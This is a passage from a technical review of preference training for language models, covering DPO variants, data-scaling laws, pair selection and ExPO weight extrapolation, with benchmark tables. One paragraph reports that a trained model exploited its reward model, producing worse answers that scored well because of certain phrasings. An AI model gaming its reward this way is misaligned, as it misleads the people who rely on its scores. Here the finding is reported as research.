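Before DPO the modified model was slightly worse, as expected after training on inferior answers. Its advantage was largest after four epochs. This is one of the few tests of a remedy at several training lengths, and it supports the idea that squeezing does damage in long runs. But each row compares two models trained for the same number of epochs, so the modified model could have been getting worse between the second epoch and the fourth, only more slowly than the other model.

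*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions of high curvature in the loss, where the push on rejected answers grows fastest. It proposes changing the optimiser to use sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique that steers training towards flatter regions, and argues theoretically that this weakens squeezing.

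### Adjusting beta during the run

A fixed beta holds every pair to the same constraint from the first step to the last. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, let it vary from pair to pair. At each step their method, epsilon-DPO, estimates how well the model would separate the two answers if beta had been slightly smaller or slightly larger. It does this by mixing the logits of the current model, $f_\theta$, with those of the reference model, $f_{\text{ref}}$:

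$$\text{smaller beta: } (1+\varepsilon)f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}} \qquad\qquad \text{larger beta: } (1-\varepsilon)f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$$

The first mixture is a little further from the reference model than the current model is, and the second is a little closer. If separation improves steadily with distance from the reference model, the method lowers beta for that pair to $\beta/(1+\varepsilon)$. If separation improves steadily as that distance shrinks, the method raises beta to $\beta/(1-\varepsilon)$. Otherwise, it leaves beta unchanged. The average beta over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the method adds negligible computation.

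On Llama 3 8B Instruct, epsilon-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4%, against 40.3% for plain DPO. On Mistral 7B Instruct, it reached 35.6%, against 26.8%. Two earlier methods also beat plain DPO on Llama. Beta-DPO, which sets one beta for a whole batch, reached 43.4%, and two versions of TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, reached 42.8% and 43.5%. Lee and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from those methods' original reports, so small differences may come from details of the set-up. Both versions of TR-DPO had higher raw win rates than epsilon-DPO, at 47.2% and 46.8% against 44.9%.

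In a separate experiment with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, TR-DPO moved further from the original SFT model than epsilon-DPO did to reach the same quality. This is a concern given the overoptimisation curve, because a reference model that moves during training no longer limits the total distance from the SFT model.

It is less clear why adaptive control helps. Beta-DPO raises beta for pairs that the model already separates widely, while Epsilon-DPO tends to raise it for pairs that the model does not separate clearly. Both papers report gains over plain DPO, so at least some of the benefit may come from replacing a badly chosen fixed value. Lee and colleagues scored checkpoints at every fifth of a run and found that stronger adaptation made both the KL divergence and the win rate climb faster, but they did not extend the run. Testing whether an adaptive beta postpones the decline would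 require training past the point where plain DPO starts to get worse.

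## How much preference data is enough?

The 20% Zephyr run had a fifth of the full run's updates and a fifth of its preference pairs, and these two shortages need different remedies. A second pass over the same pairs, a higher learning rate or an adjustment to the finished weights might make up for the missing updates, but none of these adds information about which answers people prefer. If the missing pairs matter, a developer has to collect more preference data.

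A recent theoretical result suggests that training on a fifth of the preference pairs should work almost as well as training on all of them. Results on real datasets are less consistent, and in many experiments the choice of pairs matters more than the number.

### A ceiling that rises with the logarithm of the data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that if a model may move at most $K$ nats of KL divergence from its starting point, the true reward it can gain from $M$ comparisons grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

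The intuition comes from picking the best of many random draws. Suppose the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the best of 10 draws is $1.5\sigma$ above the mean, the best of 100 is $2.5\sigma$, the best of 1,000 is $3.2\sigma$ and the best of 10,000 is $3.9\sigma$. For large $n$ this gap approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, so each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before.

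Preference training resembles this kind of selection, but the number of draws that count is capped by the smaller of two limits. The first is how far the model may move. Always giving the best of $N$ answers moves a model's output by $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, so a model allowed to move $K$ nats can choose among roughly $e^K$ answers. The second is the amount of data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and the labels carry no information about any others.

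The proof uses a simplified setting in which each possible answer has an independent Gaussian reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a random fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The list of pairs to compare is fixed before anything is learned about the rewards. The starting model's answers are also independent of the rewards, so their average reward is $\mu$.

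The first half of the proof uses the KL budget to bound the gain. A standard inequality limits how far an average can shift when a distribution changes by $K$ nats. Here it shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second half concerns the data. An answer that appears in no comparison has an expected reward of $\mu$ whatever the labels turn out to be, so choosing it gains nothing on average. All of the gain has to come from compared answers that are relevant to the prompt. There are at most $2pM$ of these on average, and no method can do better than to pick the best one. A similar inequality bounds the expected gain from that pick by $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. Since both bounds hold, the smaller one applies:

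$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that comes close to this ceiling by taking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair. This uses all $M$ comparisons and reveals the full ranking. Ranking $\sqrt{2M}$ answers instead of $2M$ halves the logarithm, so for large datasets the ceiling is at most about $\sqrt2$ times the gain. Noisy labels change the constant for small datasets but not the form of the law. The ceiling holds however a method uses the labels, so in this simplified setting it applies to DPO as well as reward models.

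### What the law predicts for a fifth of the pairs

We can apply the formula to the Zephyr recipe, but nobody has measured the results. If we ignore $p$, cutting 61,000 pairs to 12,200 lowers $\log M$ from 11.0 to 9.4 and its square root from 3.32 to 3.07, so the ceiling drops by 8%. Cutting the KL budget to a fifth would lower the ceiling by 55% when the KL budget is the tighter limit.

A small $p$ makes the loss of pairs more serious. The table uses the full bound, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $\log M$.

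| Fraction of answers relevant to a prompt ($p$) | Ceiling, 61,000 pairs | Ceiling, 12,200 pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.84σ | 4.49σ | 7% |
| 0.01 | 3.77σ | 3.32σ | 12% |
| 0.001 | 3.10σ | 2.54σ | 18% |
| 0.0001 | 2.27σ | 1.57σ | 31% |
| 0.00001 | 1.26σ | 0.66σ | 48% |

As $p$ shrinks further, the loss approaches 55%, because the ceiling then grows with $\sqrt M$ and no longer with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

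Taken literally, $p$ is tiny for a chat dataset, because an answer to a question about tax law, for example, is relevant to hardly any other prompts. But what a trained model learns from one comparison also affects its answers to other questions. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylised measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts, and they do not estimate it, so the 8% figure is optimistic.

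### The test on reward models

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large reward model labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The team then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these labelled pairs. Each small model picked the best of $N$ answers to each of 128 new prompts, with $N$ as high as 8,192, and the large model scored the picks. For each dataset size, the team reported the highest gain at any $N$, so the law describes the peak but not the decline at larger $N$.

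The curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When random labeling reversed about a third of the preferences, it explained 95 to 96%. Replacing best-of-$N$ with policy tilting, which reweights the 8,192 answers by the exponential of their scores, made almost no difference. A straight line in $M$ explained only about half the variation, so diminishing returns are well established here.

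The exact form is less certain. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\log M$ fitted as well as one in $\sqrt{\log M}$, although the square root fitted better for the larger reward models. The two curves are hard to distinguish because $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The fit also treats $a$ as a free parameter, so it supports the shape of the curve but not the 8% loss, which assumes that the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$.

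Real comparisons also seem to help less than the formula with $p=1$ implies. Picking the best of 8,192 answers uses 8 nats. If the reward models had reached the ceiling with $p=1$, the KL budget would have become the tighter limit at about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would not have helped. But the gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. Either comparisons carry over poorly between prompts, in which case losing pairs reduces the gain by more than 8%, or trained reward models learn less from them than the theory allows.

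The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more preference pairs from the effect of more training steps either. Each reward model made one pass through its data in batches of 600, so the smallest dataset gave one update on two prompts and the largest gave 500 updates on 1,000 prompts. A reward model trained for a single update is undertrained, and that must explain some of its weakness. Aouad and colleagues leave human labels and language model training to future work, and they did not test DPO.

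### More prompts without more labels

Reinforcement learning on a reward model uses preference pairs to train the reward model and unlabelled prompts for the language model to answer. Extra prompts allow a longer run, and so a larger $K$, but do not change $M$. If the law holds, they should help only until the reward model's information is used up.

In an early study, *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained 9-billion-parameter language models on more than 200,000 prompts using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then flattened out, while the reward kept climbing. Sampling more answers to each prompt also brought diminishing returns. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 for the supervised fine-tuned model to 52.3 with four answers per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen.

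Adding training data for the reward model was more effective. Hou and colleagues trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. Adding questions improved the reward model almost linearly, and for a given number of examples, using more questions with fewer solutions each worked better than the reverse. In the law's terms, comparisons spread over more questions probably have a larger effective $p$.

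A larger experiment at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shows that extra prompts can do harm. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million newly collected prompts to an original million. A model with about 25 billion parameters scored 37.7 on their tests whether it was trained on the original million or all six million. With the larger set, scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then declined.

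The team found that the reward model rated the language model's answer above the reference answer for about 90% of the new prompts. Many of these answers were worse than the references but scored well because of certain phrasings. The team then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, where the language model had more to learn and fewer ways to exploit the reward model, and added these to the original million. They also trained on coding and mathematics first. Together, the two changes raised the score to 38.8. On a harder test, selecting the prompts raised the score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1, and training on coding and mathematics first raised it further to 35.4.

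Shen and colleagues then relaxed the filter to keep 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%, and the results were noticeably worse. For the main comparison, they took the best checkpoint from the first 4,000 steps of each run, so the improvement came from which prompts the model saw rather than from longer training.

How long training kept improving scores depended on where the reward came from. On tasks where a program checked the answers, scores rose throughout training. Where a reward model compared each answer with a known correct one, scores rose until about step 2,800. With an ordinary reward model, they rose only until about step 2,100, and more prompts would not have extended the improvement because the reward model was the limitation.

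### More pairs for DPO

In DPO every example carries a label, so adding data does raise $M$. In *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) combined three open datasets into 67,248 training pairs and ran DPO on random subsets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. They started from a chat model based on Mistral 7B and repeated everything with three random seeds. They used GPT-4-style judging on MT-Bench to compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's, and measured improvement as the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

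Larger subsets generally did better, but performance dipped markedly at 60% and then recovered. Two of the three runs followed similar paths, while the third diverged in the middle. Bernardelle and Demartini take this as evidence that it matters which pairs a subset contains. Chance may explain part of the variation, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and scores can easily swing by a few points.

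The highest improvement was 19.1 points, and the average over the five subset sizes was 15.4. The other four sizes therefore averaged about 14.4 points, or three-quarters of the peak. This fits a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, though the shorter runs had fewer updates as well as fewer pairs.

Training on each dataset separately gave a more surprising result.

| Training data | Pairs | Best improvement | Average over subset sizes |
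|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (conversations) | 6,048 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Orca (questions and answers) | 10,320 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 50,880 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three combined | 67,248 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

UltraFeedback has more than eight times as many pairs as Capybara, but its best result was less than a point higher. The combined set is only a third larger than UltraFeedback but did more than twice as well. Even the smaller mixed subsets, most of them no larger than UltraFeedback, did better on average than UltraFeedback's best result. Variety seems to have mattered more than the number of pairs, as it did for the reward models of Hou and colleagues.

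No experiment here identifies a minimum dataset size, but several show that a few thousand pairs are enough for a clear improvement. The 6,048 Capybara pairs are one example. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) provides another, starting from an SFT model with 8 billion parameters and a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%. The rate rose to 20.9% with pairs for 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations, and to 36.5% with pairs for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts.

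The larger dataset brought almost three times the gain of the smaller one, although its $\sqrt{\log M}$ is only 12% higher. This doesn't refute the law, since win rates are not rewards and the two datasets contain different prompts and answers. The number of updates probably also differed greatly. In batches of 128, as in the Zephyr recipe, 4,603 pairs would make only 36 steps per epoch and 41,633 would make 325. A developer with a few thousand pairs might get much more from them with smaller batches or several passes.

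### Better preferred answers

Pan and colleagues also varied the quality of the answers while leaving the number of pairs alone. For each prompt they gathered five answers and ranked them with a separate reward model. They then built one set of pairs in which the rejected answer was always the worst and the preferred answer varied, and another in which the preferred answer was always the best and the rejected answer varied. These are the length-controlled win rates on UltraFeedback:

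| Quality of the answer that varied | As the preferred answer, against the worst | As the rejected answer, against the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Best | 36.5% | – |

Improving the preferred answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer from high to worst quality added 2.9. On Open Assistant 2, the corresponding gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points.

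Improving the preferred answers usually also widens the quality gap within each pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Widening the gap by substituting worse rejected answers, with the preferred answers unchanged, raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. It rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points when they improved the preferred answers and kept the gap about the same.

Their theory offers a reason. If the preferred answers to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, they derive the model that minimises the DPO loss as

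$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

When beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, leaving $\pi_w$, so the model learns to write like the preferred answers but no better. Making bad rejected answers worse has little effect on the outcome because it mostly changes $\pi_l$ where $\pi_w$ is already small.

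Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the data. This can't hold exactly in a real network, where training on one answer shifts the probability of many others, as the "No" and "Never" experiment showed. Still, DPO does not directly train the model toward answers missing from the data.

Ordinary SFT on the preferred answers did almost as well as DPO on UltraFeedback, as we might expect if those answers matter this much. Its length-controlled win rate was 35.8%, against 36.5% for DPO. DPO had a clearer lead on other tests, scoring 62.2 against 57.1 for truthfulness and 77.4 against 74.1 for following precise instructions, so the rejected answers do contribute something. The Zephyr team had seen MT-Bench scores fall after SFT on preferred answers. Their preferred answers may have been weaker, since Pan and colleagues added answers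 from newer models and selected the best of five.

### Fewer and easier pairs

Some preference pairs make a model worse, at least at its current size. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, first checked whether "difficult" pairs exist. They tracked when four models, with ten runs each, learned to rank each of 300 held-out pairs correctly. The order was much the same every time, so some pairs seem harder than others whatever the training data.

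Gao and colleagues then built a filter that splits the dataset at random into two halves, runs DPO on each half and measures the loss of every pair under the model that did not train on it. After three such splits, the pairs with the highest average loss count as difficult. The team kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback and trained on it for one pass, from easy to hard.

| Starting model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
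|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SFT only | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO on all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO on the easiest half | 27.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT only | 6.2% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO on all pairs | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO on the easiest half | 24.9% | 25.3% |

Training on half the pairs, and therefore with half the updates, produced a much better model. The figures for DPO on all pairs come from an earlier paper, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap. But Gao and colleagues also ran both methods themselves on four models and two datasets, tuning the learning rate for ordinary DPO, and training on the easy pairs did better each time. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

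Answer length explains part of the result. The raw win rate rose more than the length-controlled one, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. Models learn early to prefer longer answers, so pairs whose preferred answer is longer are likely to count as easy.

They attribute the harm from difficult pairs to the model's limited capacity. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, performance did not recover, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main problem. But the pairs could also have been near-ties with no right answer, in which case reversing the labels wouldn't help. Comparing models of different sizes gives better support for the capacity explanation. On a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, the best share to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. A larger model may therefore need a larger dataset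 to reach its best result.

The filter takes about 3.5 times as much computing time as ordinary DPO, not counting the time to score the pairs. Its six runs on half the data take as much computing time as three full epochs, and the final run adds half an epoch. It can save computing time only if several models share one selection. The benefit was smaller when a 3-billion-parameter model chose the pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one.

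### Comparing whole datasets

Developers who use open data mostly choose between ready-made collections. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO with the same settings on five of these collections, including TuluDPO, the preference data from the open Tulu 3 training recipe. The table gives the average score over 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following and programming.

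| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

Preference training raised Llama's average score by 3.9 points with TuluDPO and 0.3 with HelpSteer. The averages also hide large trade-offs. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but lowered its score on a set of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. Qwen did not show the same drop.

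Djuhera and colleagues then scored both answers in each pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five collections, its scores matched the labels for only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches must be the reward model's mistakes, but the team found that pairs with the worse answer labeled as preferred were common and harmed training. They dropped noisy and redundant pairs and combined the rest into a dataset that was 30% smaller than TuluDPO and outperformed it on key benchmarks.

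By contrast, Aouad and colleagues' law held despite random errors in a third of the labels. But those errors fell mostly on near-ties, and the reward models' training data had up to 300 comparisons for each prompt, so mistakes could average out. A typical DPO dataset has one pair per prompt, so a wrong label has less to offset it.

### When pairs are the limit

None of these studies held the number of DPO updates fixed while varying the number of distinct pairs. The shortened Zephyr runs come closest. A higher learning rate or a second pass over the same pairs improved the 20% run, so that run had too few updates to learn all it could from its pairs.

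A third pass over the same 12,200 pairs did more harm than good, whereas longer runs on new pairs kept scoring higher. For that model and that reward score, 12,200 pairs seem to have been enough for about 190 steps but too few for 290. The number of useful passes varies, since the original Zephyr, with more pairs and a larger beta, did better after three passes than after one.

Training for more steps is also a poor substitute for adding pairs when the data don't cover what the model will have to do. UltraFeedback raised Llama's HumanEval score by 3.7 points, while dedicated code pairs raised it by 12.8, and further passes over UltraFeedback seem unlikely to close that gap. The same applies when the preferred answers are mediocre. Pan and colleagues reached only 25.8% with more than 41,000 pairs whose preferred answers were of low quality. Replacing those answers added over ten points with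 the same number of pairs.

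## Can the weights of a short run be extended to match a full run?

In one controlled experiment, the weights of a short run could be extended to match a full run. Zheng and colleagues took the Zephyr model trained for 20% of the usual steps and moved its weights further in the direction training had already moved them. This raised its length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the full run's 17.3%. Runs of 5%, 10% and 40% of the steps also improved, but stayed below the full run. The adjustment needs no training, only a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each weight.

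*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) first described the method, called ExPO, for model extrapolation. A revised paper appeared in 2025 at ACL, a large conference on language processing.

### How ExPO works

ExPO starts from two sets of weights, those of the SFT model, $\theta_0$, and those of the model that preference training made from it, $\theta_1$. It subtracts the first from the second to get the change that training made, then adds alpha times that change to the trained model:

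$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

The same alpha applies to every weight, and an alpha of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. An alpha of 1 doubles the total change from the SFT model, and an alpha of 2.5 makes it three and a half times as large. The result is a single model of the same size that runs as fast as the original.

The idea comes from weight averaging. When Zheng and colleagues averaged the weights of an SFT model and its preference-trained successor, the mixture's reward score usually fell between theirs. They then asked whether the trained model might itself be such a mixture, lying a fraction $\gamma$ of the way from the SFT model to some better one. If so, the better model lies at $\alpha = 1/\gamma - 1$. For example, $\alpha = 8$ means training had covered a ninth of the distance.

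The formula doesn't give the right alpha, so the developer has to search for it. For each candidate value, the developer builds the extrapolated model, generates answers to held-out prompts (here about 1,000 from UltraFeedback), scores them with a reward model and keeps the alpha with the highest mean score. For the 20% run, Zheng and colleagues first tried 2 and 4. Compared with no extrapolation, 2 gave a much better model and 4 gave a worse one. They then tried 1, 3 and 2.5, and settled on 2.5. The range of useful values can be narrow. For the 40% run, 0.5 was the best value they tried, and 0.6 was already worse than no extrapolation.

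The search can be illustrated with a model that has only two weights. Suppose SFT ends at (1, 2) and a short preference run moves the weights to (1.2, 2.1), a change of (0.2, 0.1). Suppose the best weights are (2, 2.2), and that quality is 100 minus 50 times the squared distance from them. The developer doesn't know this formula but can measure quality for any pair of weights.

| Alpha | Weights | Quality | First-order estimate |
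|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (the SFT model) | (1.0, 2.0) | 48.0 | 50.5 |
| 0 (the short run) | (1.2, 2.1) | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 1 | (1.4, 2.2) | 82.0 | 84.5 |
| 2 | (1.6, 2.3) | 91.5 | 101.5 |
| 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | 96.0 | 118.5 |
| 4 | (2.0, 2.5) | 95.5 | 135.5 |
| 8 | (2.8, 2.9) | 43.5 | 203.5 |

A search over whole-number values of alpha would pick 3. The exact peak is at 3.4, where quality is 96.4. No alpha reaches 100 because the line misses the best weights. Further training could change direction to move towards them, but ExPO can only continue along the line. *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026), which compares several families of extrapolation methods, lists this kind as needing no backward passes (the computation ordinary training uses to work out which way to move each weight) and having no correction step.

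### Why a straight line might work

The last column of the table comes from the argument that Zheng and colleagues give for the method. Write $\Omega(\theta)$ for how well a model with weights $\theta$ satisfies human preferences, and $\Delta\theta$ for the change $\theta_1-\theta_0$. For a small enough step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\Omega(\theta_1 + \alpha\Delta\theta) \approx \Omega(\theta_1) + \alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

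The product on the right is the slope of quality along the direction of training, measured at the trained model. If quality was still rising when training stopped, the slope is positive, so a small step further must raise quality. In the toy model the gradient at (1.2, 2.1) is (80, 10), so the slope is 80 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 17 points per unit of alpha. This slope gives a good estimate of the change in quality at an alpha of 1, but the estimate is useless at 4.

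Two observations support the argument. First, preference training changes the weights very little, by 0.036 in the Zephyr recipe against 0.988 for SFT, and a linear approximation is safest over short distances. Second, models made by averaging the SFT and trained weights score between the two, which suggests that quality rises fairly steadily along the line from the SFT model to the trained one. The slope is therefore likely to be still positive at $\theta_1$, though quality could peak exactly there.

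The small change may be largely due to the training settings. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports SFT and DPO runs at the same learning rate on UltraFeedback. Over the range where its short and long runs overlapped, the relative change in the weights was 0.43 to 0.60% for SFT and 0.19 to 0.29% for DPO. SFT thus changed the weights about twice as much as DPO, compared with about 27 times as much in the Zephyr recipe. Preference training usually runs at a much lower learning rate than SFT, which probably accounts for most of the difference. A developer who ran DPO at a higher rate couldn't assume the change would be small.

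A larger gap is that the argument is local. It implies only that some small step helps, but the best alpha for the 10% run was 8. That put the extrapolated model nine times as far from the SFT model as the 10% run's own model, well beyond anything training had reached. Even the full run, which changed the weights only slightly, altered the probabilities of whole answers by factors of $e^{100}$ or more. A change nine times the short run's is therefore hard to treat as small in the sense the Taylor expansion requires.

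A different approximation may explain why such long steps can work. Suppose that the model's logits, and not its quality, change linearly with the weights. Then, leaving aside the rescaling of probabilities at each token, the extrapolated model is

$$\pi_2(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_1(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Under this assumption, every log-ratio between the trained model and the SFT model grows by a factor of $1+\alpha$. If a short run has opened a gap of 20 nats between the preferred and the rejected answer, an $\alpha$ of 2.5 widens it to 70. The short run must have gotten the relative sizes of the log-ratios about right and only made them all too small. Quality need not change linearly.

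The same formula also applies to finished runs. A model that has reached the optimum for a given beta is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(r/\beta)$, so the extrapolated model is proportional to $\pi_0\exp((1+\alpha)\,r/\beta)$, which is the optimum for a beta of $\beta/(1+\alpha)$. On this reading, extrapolating the full Zephyr run with an alpha of 0.3 resembles retraining it to convergence with beta at 0.0077 instead of 0.01. An improvement from ExPO may therefore mean only that the penalty was too strong, not that the run had too few steps. Weakening the penalty helps only up to the peak of the overoptimisation curve. Zheng and colleagues also suspect that the penalty and noise in the preference labels are among the reasons trained models stop short of their best.

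### The extrapolated Zephyr runs

The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 results. The 5% run (about 24 steps) comes from the 2024 version of the paper. "Gap closed" is the improvement in length-controlled win rate from extrapolation, as a share of the difference between the short run and the plain full run.

| Share of the steps | Alpha | Length-controlled, plain | Length-controlled, extrapolated | Gap closed | Raw, plain | Raw, extrapolated |
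|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 9.1% | 14.7% | 68% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 8 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 86% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 191% | 8.6% | 22.7% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 74% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% | – | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The result at the top is the most surprising. After 24 steps the model was barely distinguishable from the SFT model, which scores 8.7%, but multiplying the change in its weights by 26 closed two-thirds of the gap to the full run. Much of what the full run learns seems to be roughly in place very early, but at too small a scale to show in the answers.

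After extrapolation, three of the four short runs overtake the full run on raw win rate, but only one does on the length-controlled rate, and the other three stay below it. Longer answers explain some of the difference. Answers at the best alphas typically averaged 500 to 600 tokens on the held-out prompts, compared with 294 for the 20% run without extrapolation. The length-controlled figures are therefore more reliable.

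The evidence for that one success is respectable but not overwhelming. With 805 instructions, the standard error of the difference between two models at these levels is at most about two points, so the 4.0-point lead over the plain full run is about two standard errors, and it was the best of four attempts. Nobody trained the 20% model again on a different fifth of the data, so we can't tell from the table how much the result depends on which pairs the model was trained on.

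The results also don't improve steadily with longer training. After extrapolation, a 40% run scored nearly five points lower than the 20% run, despite training for twice as many steps on twice as many pairs. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models trained for longer learn to write long answers, and that extrapolation exaggerates this habit. That may be right, but the full run trained even longer and still extrapolated well, reaching 20.2%. Chance differences between single training runs are at least as plausible an explanation for some of the pattern.

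The alphas are more regular than the win rates. If a run moved the weights in a straight line at a speed set by the learning rate, a 10% run would cover a tenth of the full run's distance, and multiplying its weight change by 10 would reach the same place. The multipliers found by the search were 26, 9, 3.5 and 1.5 for the 5, 10, 20 and 40% runs, all within a factor of two of the 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 that this rule predicts. Real runs don't move in straight lines, and the comparison is based on five searches, so the rule is at most a reasonable place to start looking for alpha.

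### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues also applied ExPO to finished models that other groups had released. They needed models whose SFT weights were also public, which ruled out the official Llama, Gemma and Qwen chat models because their developers published only the final versions. They used twelve models, ranging from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters.

| Model | Preference training | Alpha | Length-controlled win rate, before and after | Raw gain (points) | MT-Bench gain |
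|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | DPO | 0.3 | 10.0% → 13.6% | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | DPO | 0.1 | 13.2% → 14.0% | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Starling 7B alpha | Reinforcement learning | 0.2 | 18.3% → 19.5% | 3.2 | 0.09 |
| Starling 7B beta | Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 25.8% → 26.4% | 3.0 | 0.08 |
| Snorkel 7B | Iterative DPO | 0.3 | 24.0% → 26.4% | 4.1 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B (Salesforce) | Iterative DPO | 0.3 | 36.0% → 37.8% | 3.5 | 0.37 |
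| InternLM2 1.8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 4.0% → 4.3% | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 7B | Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 18.3% → 22.7% | 7.6 | 0.66 |
| InternLM2 20B | Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 24.9% → 27.2% | 10.1 | 0.13 |
| Tulu 2 7B | DPO | 0.5 | 10.2% → 11.7% | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| Tulu 2 13B | DPO | 0.5 | 15.5% → 17.6% | 4.3 | 0.26 |
| Tulu 2 70B | DPO | 0.5 | 21.2% → 25.7% | 7.6 | 0.24 |

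All twelve models improved on all three measures. The average gain in length-controlled win rate is 2.1 points (ranging from 0.3 to 4.5), and the average raw gain is 4.4, so about half of the raw improvement disappears after controlling for length. Several of the gains are smaller than the standard error. But if ExPO did nothing and each model were equally likely to go up or down, all twelve would go up only about once in 4,000 tries. Some of the models are closely related, which weakens that calculation, but a small real benefit is still by far the most likely explanation.

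Most of the MT-Bench gains are tiny. Seven are below 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

In seven of the twelve searches, the best alpha was 0.5, the largest value Zheng and colleagues allowed. Those models' reward scores might have kept rising at higher values, so the table may understate how much ExPO can improve them. At the other extreme, the best alpha for Zephyr 7B beta was only 0.1, and the model gained little. It had trained for three epochs and strongly overfitted its preference pairs, which may be why moving its weights further in the same direction helped so little.

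These results show that ExPO works on more than one base model, and with reinforcement learning as well as DPO. But they aren't evidence that it can replace training steps, because all twelve models had completed their developers' full training schedules. The alphas are also far smaller than the 2.5 and 8 needed for the short Zephyr runs. The only evidence that a fifth of a run is enough still comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on one dataset.

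### What it costs

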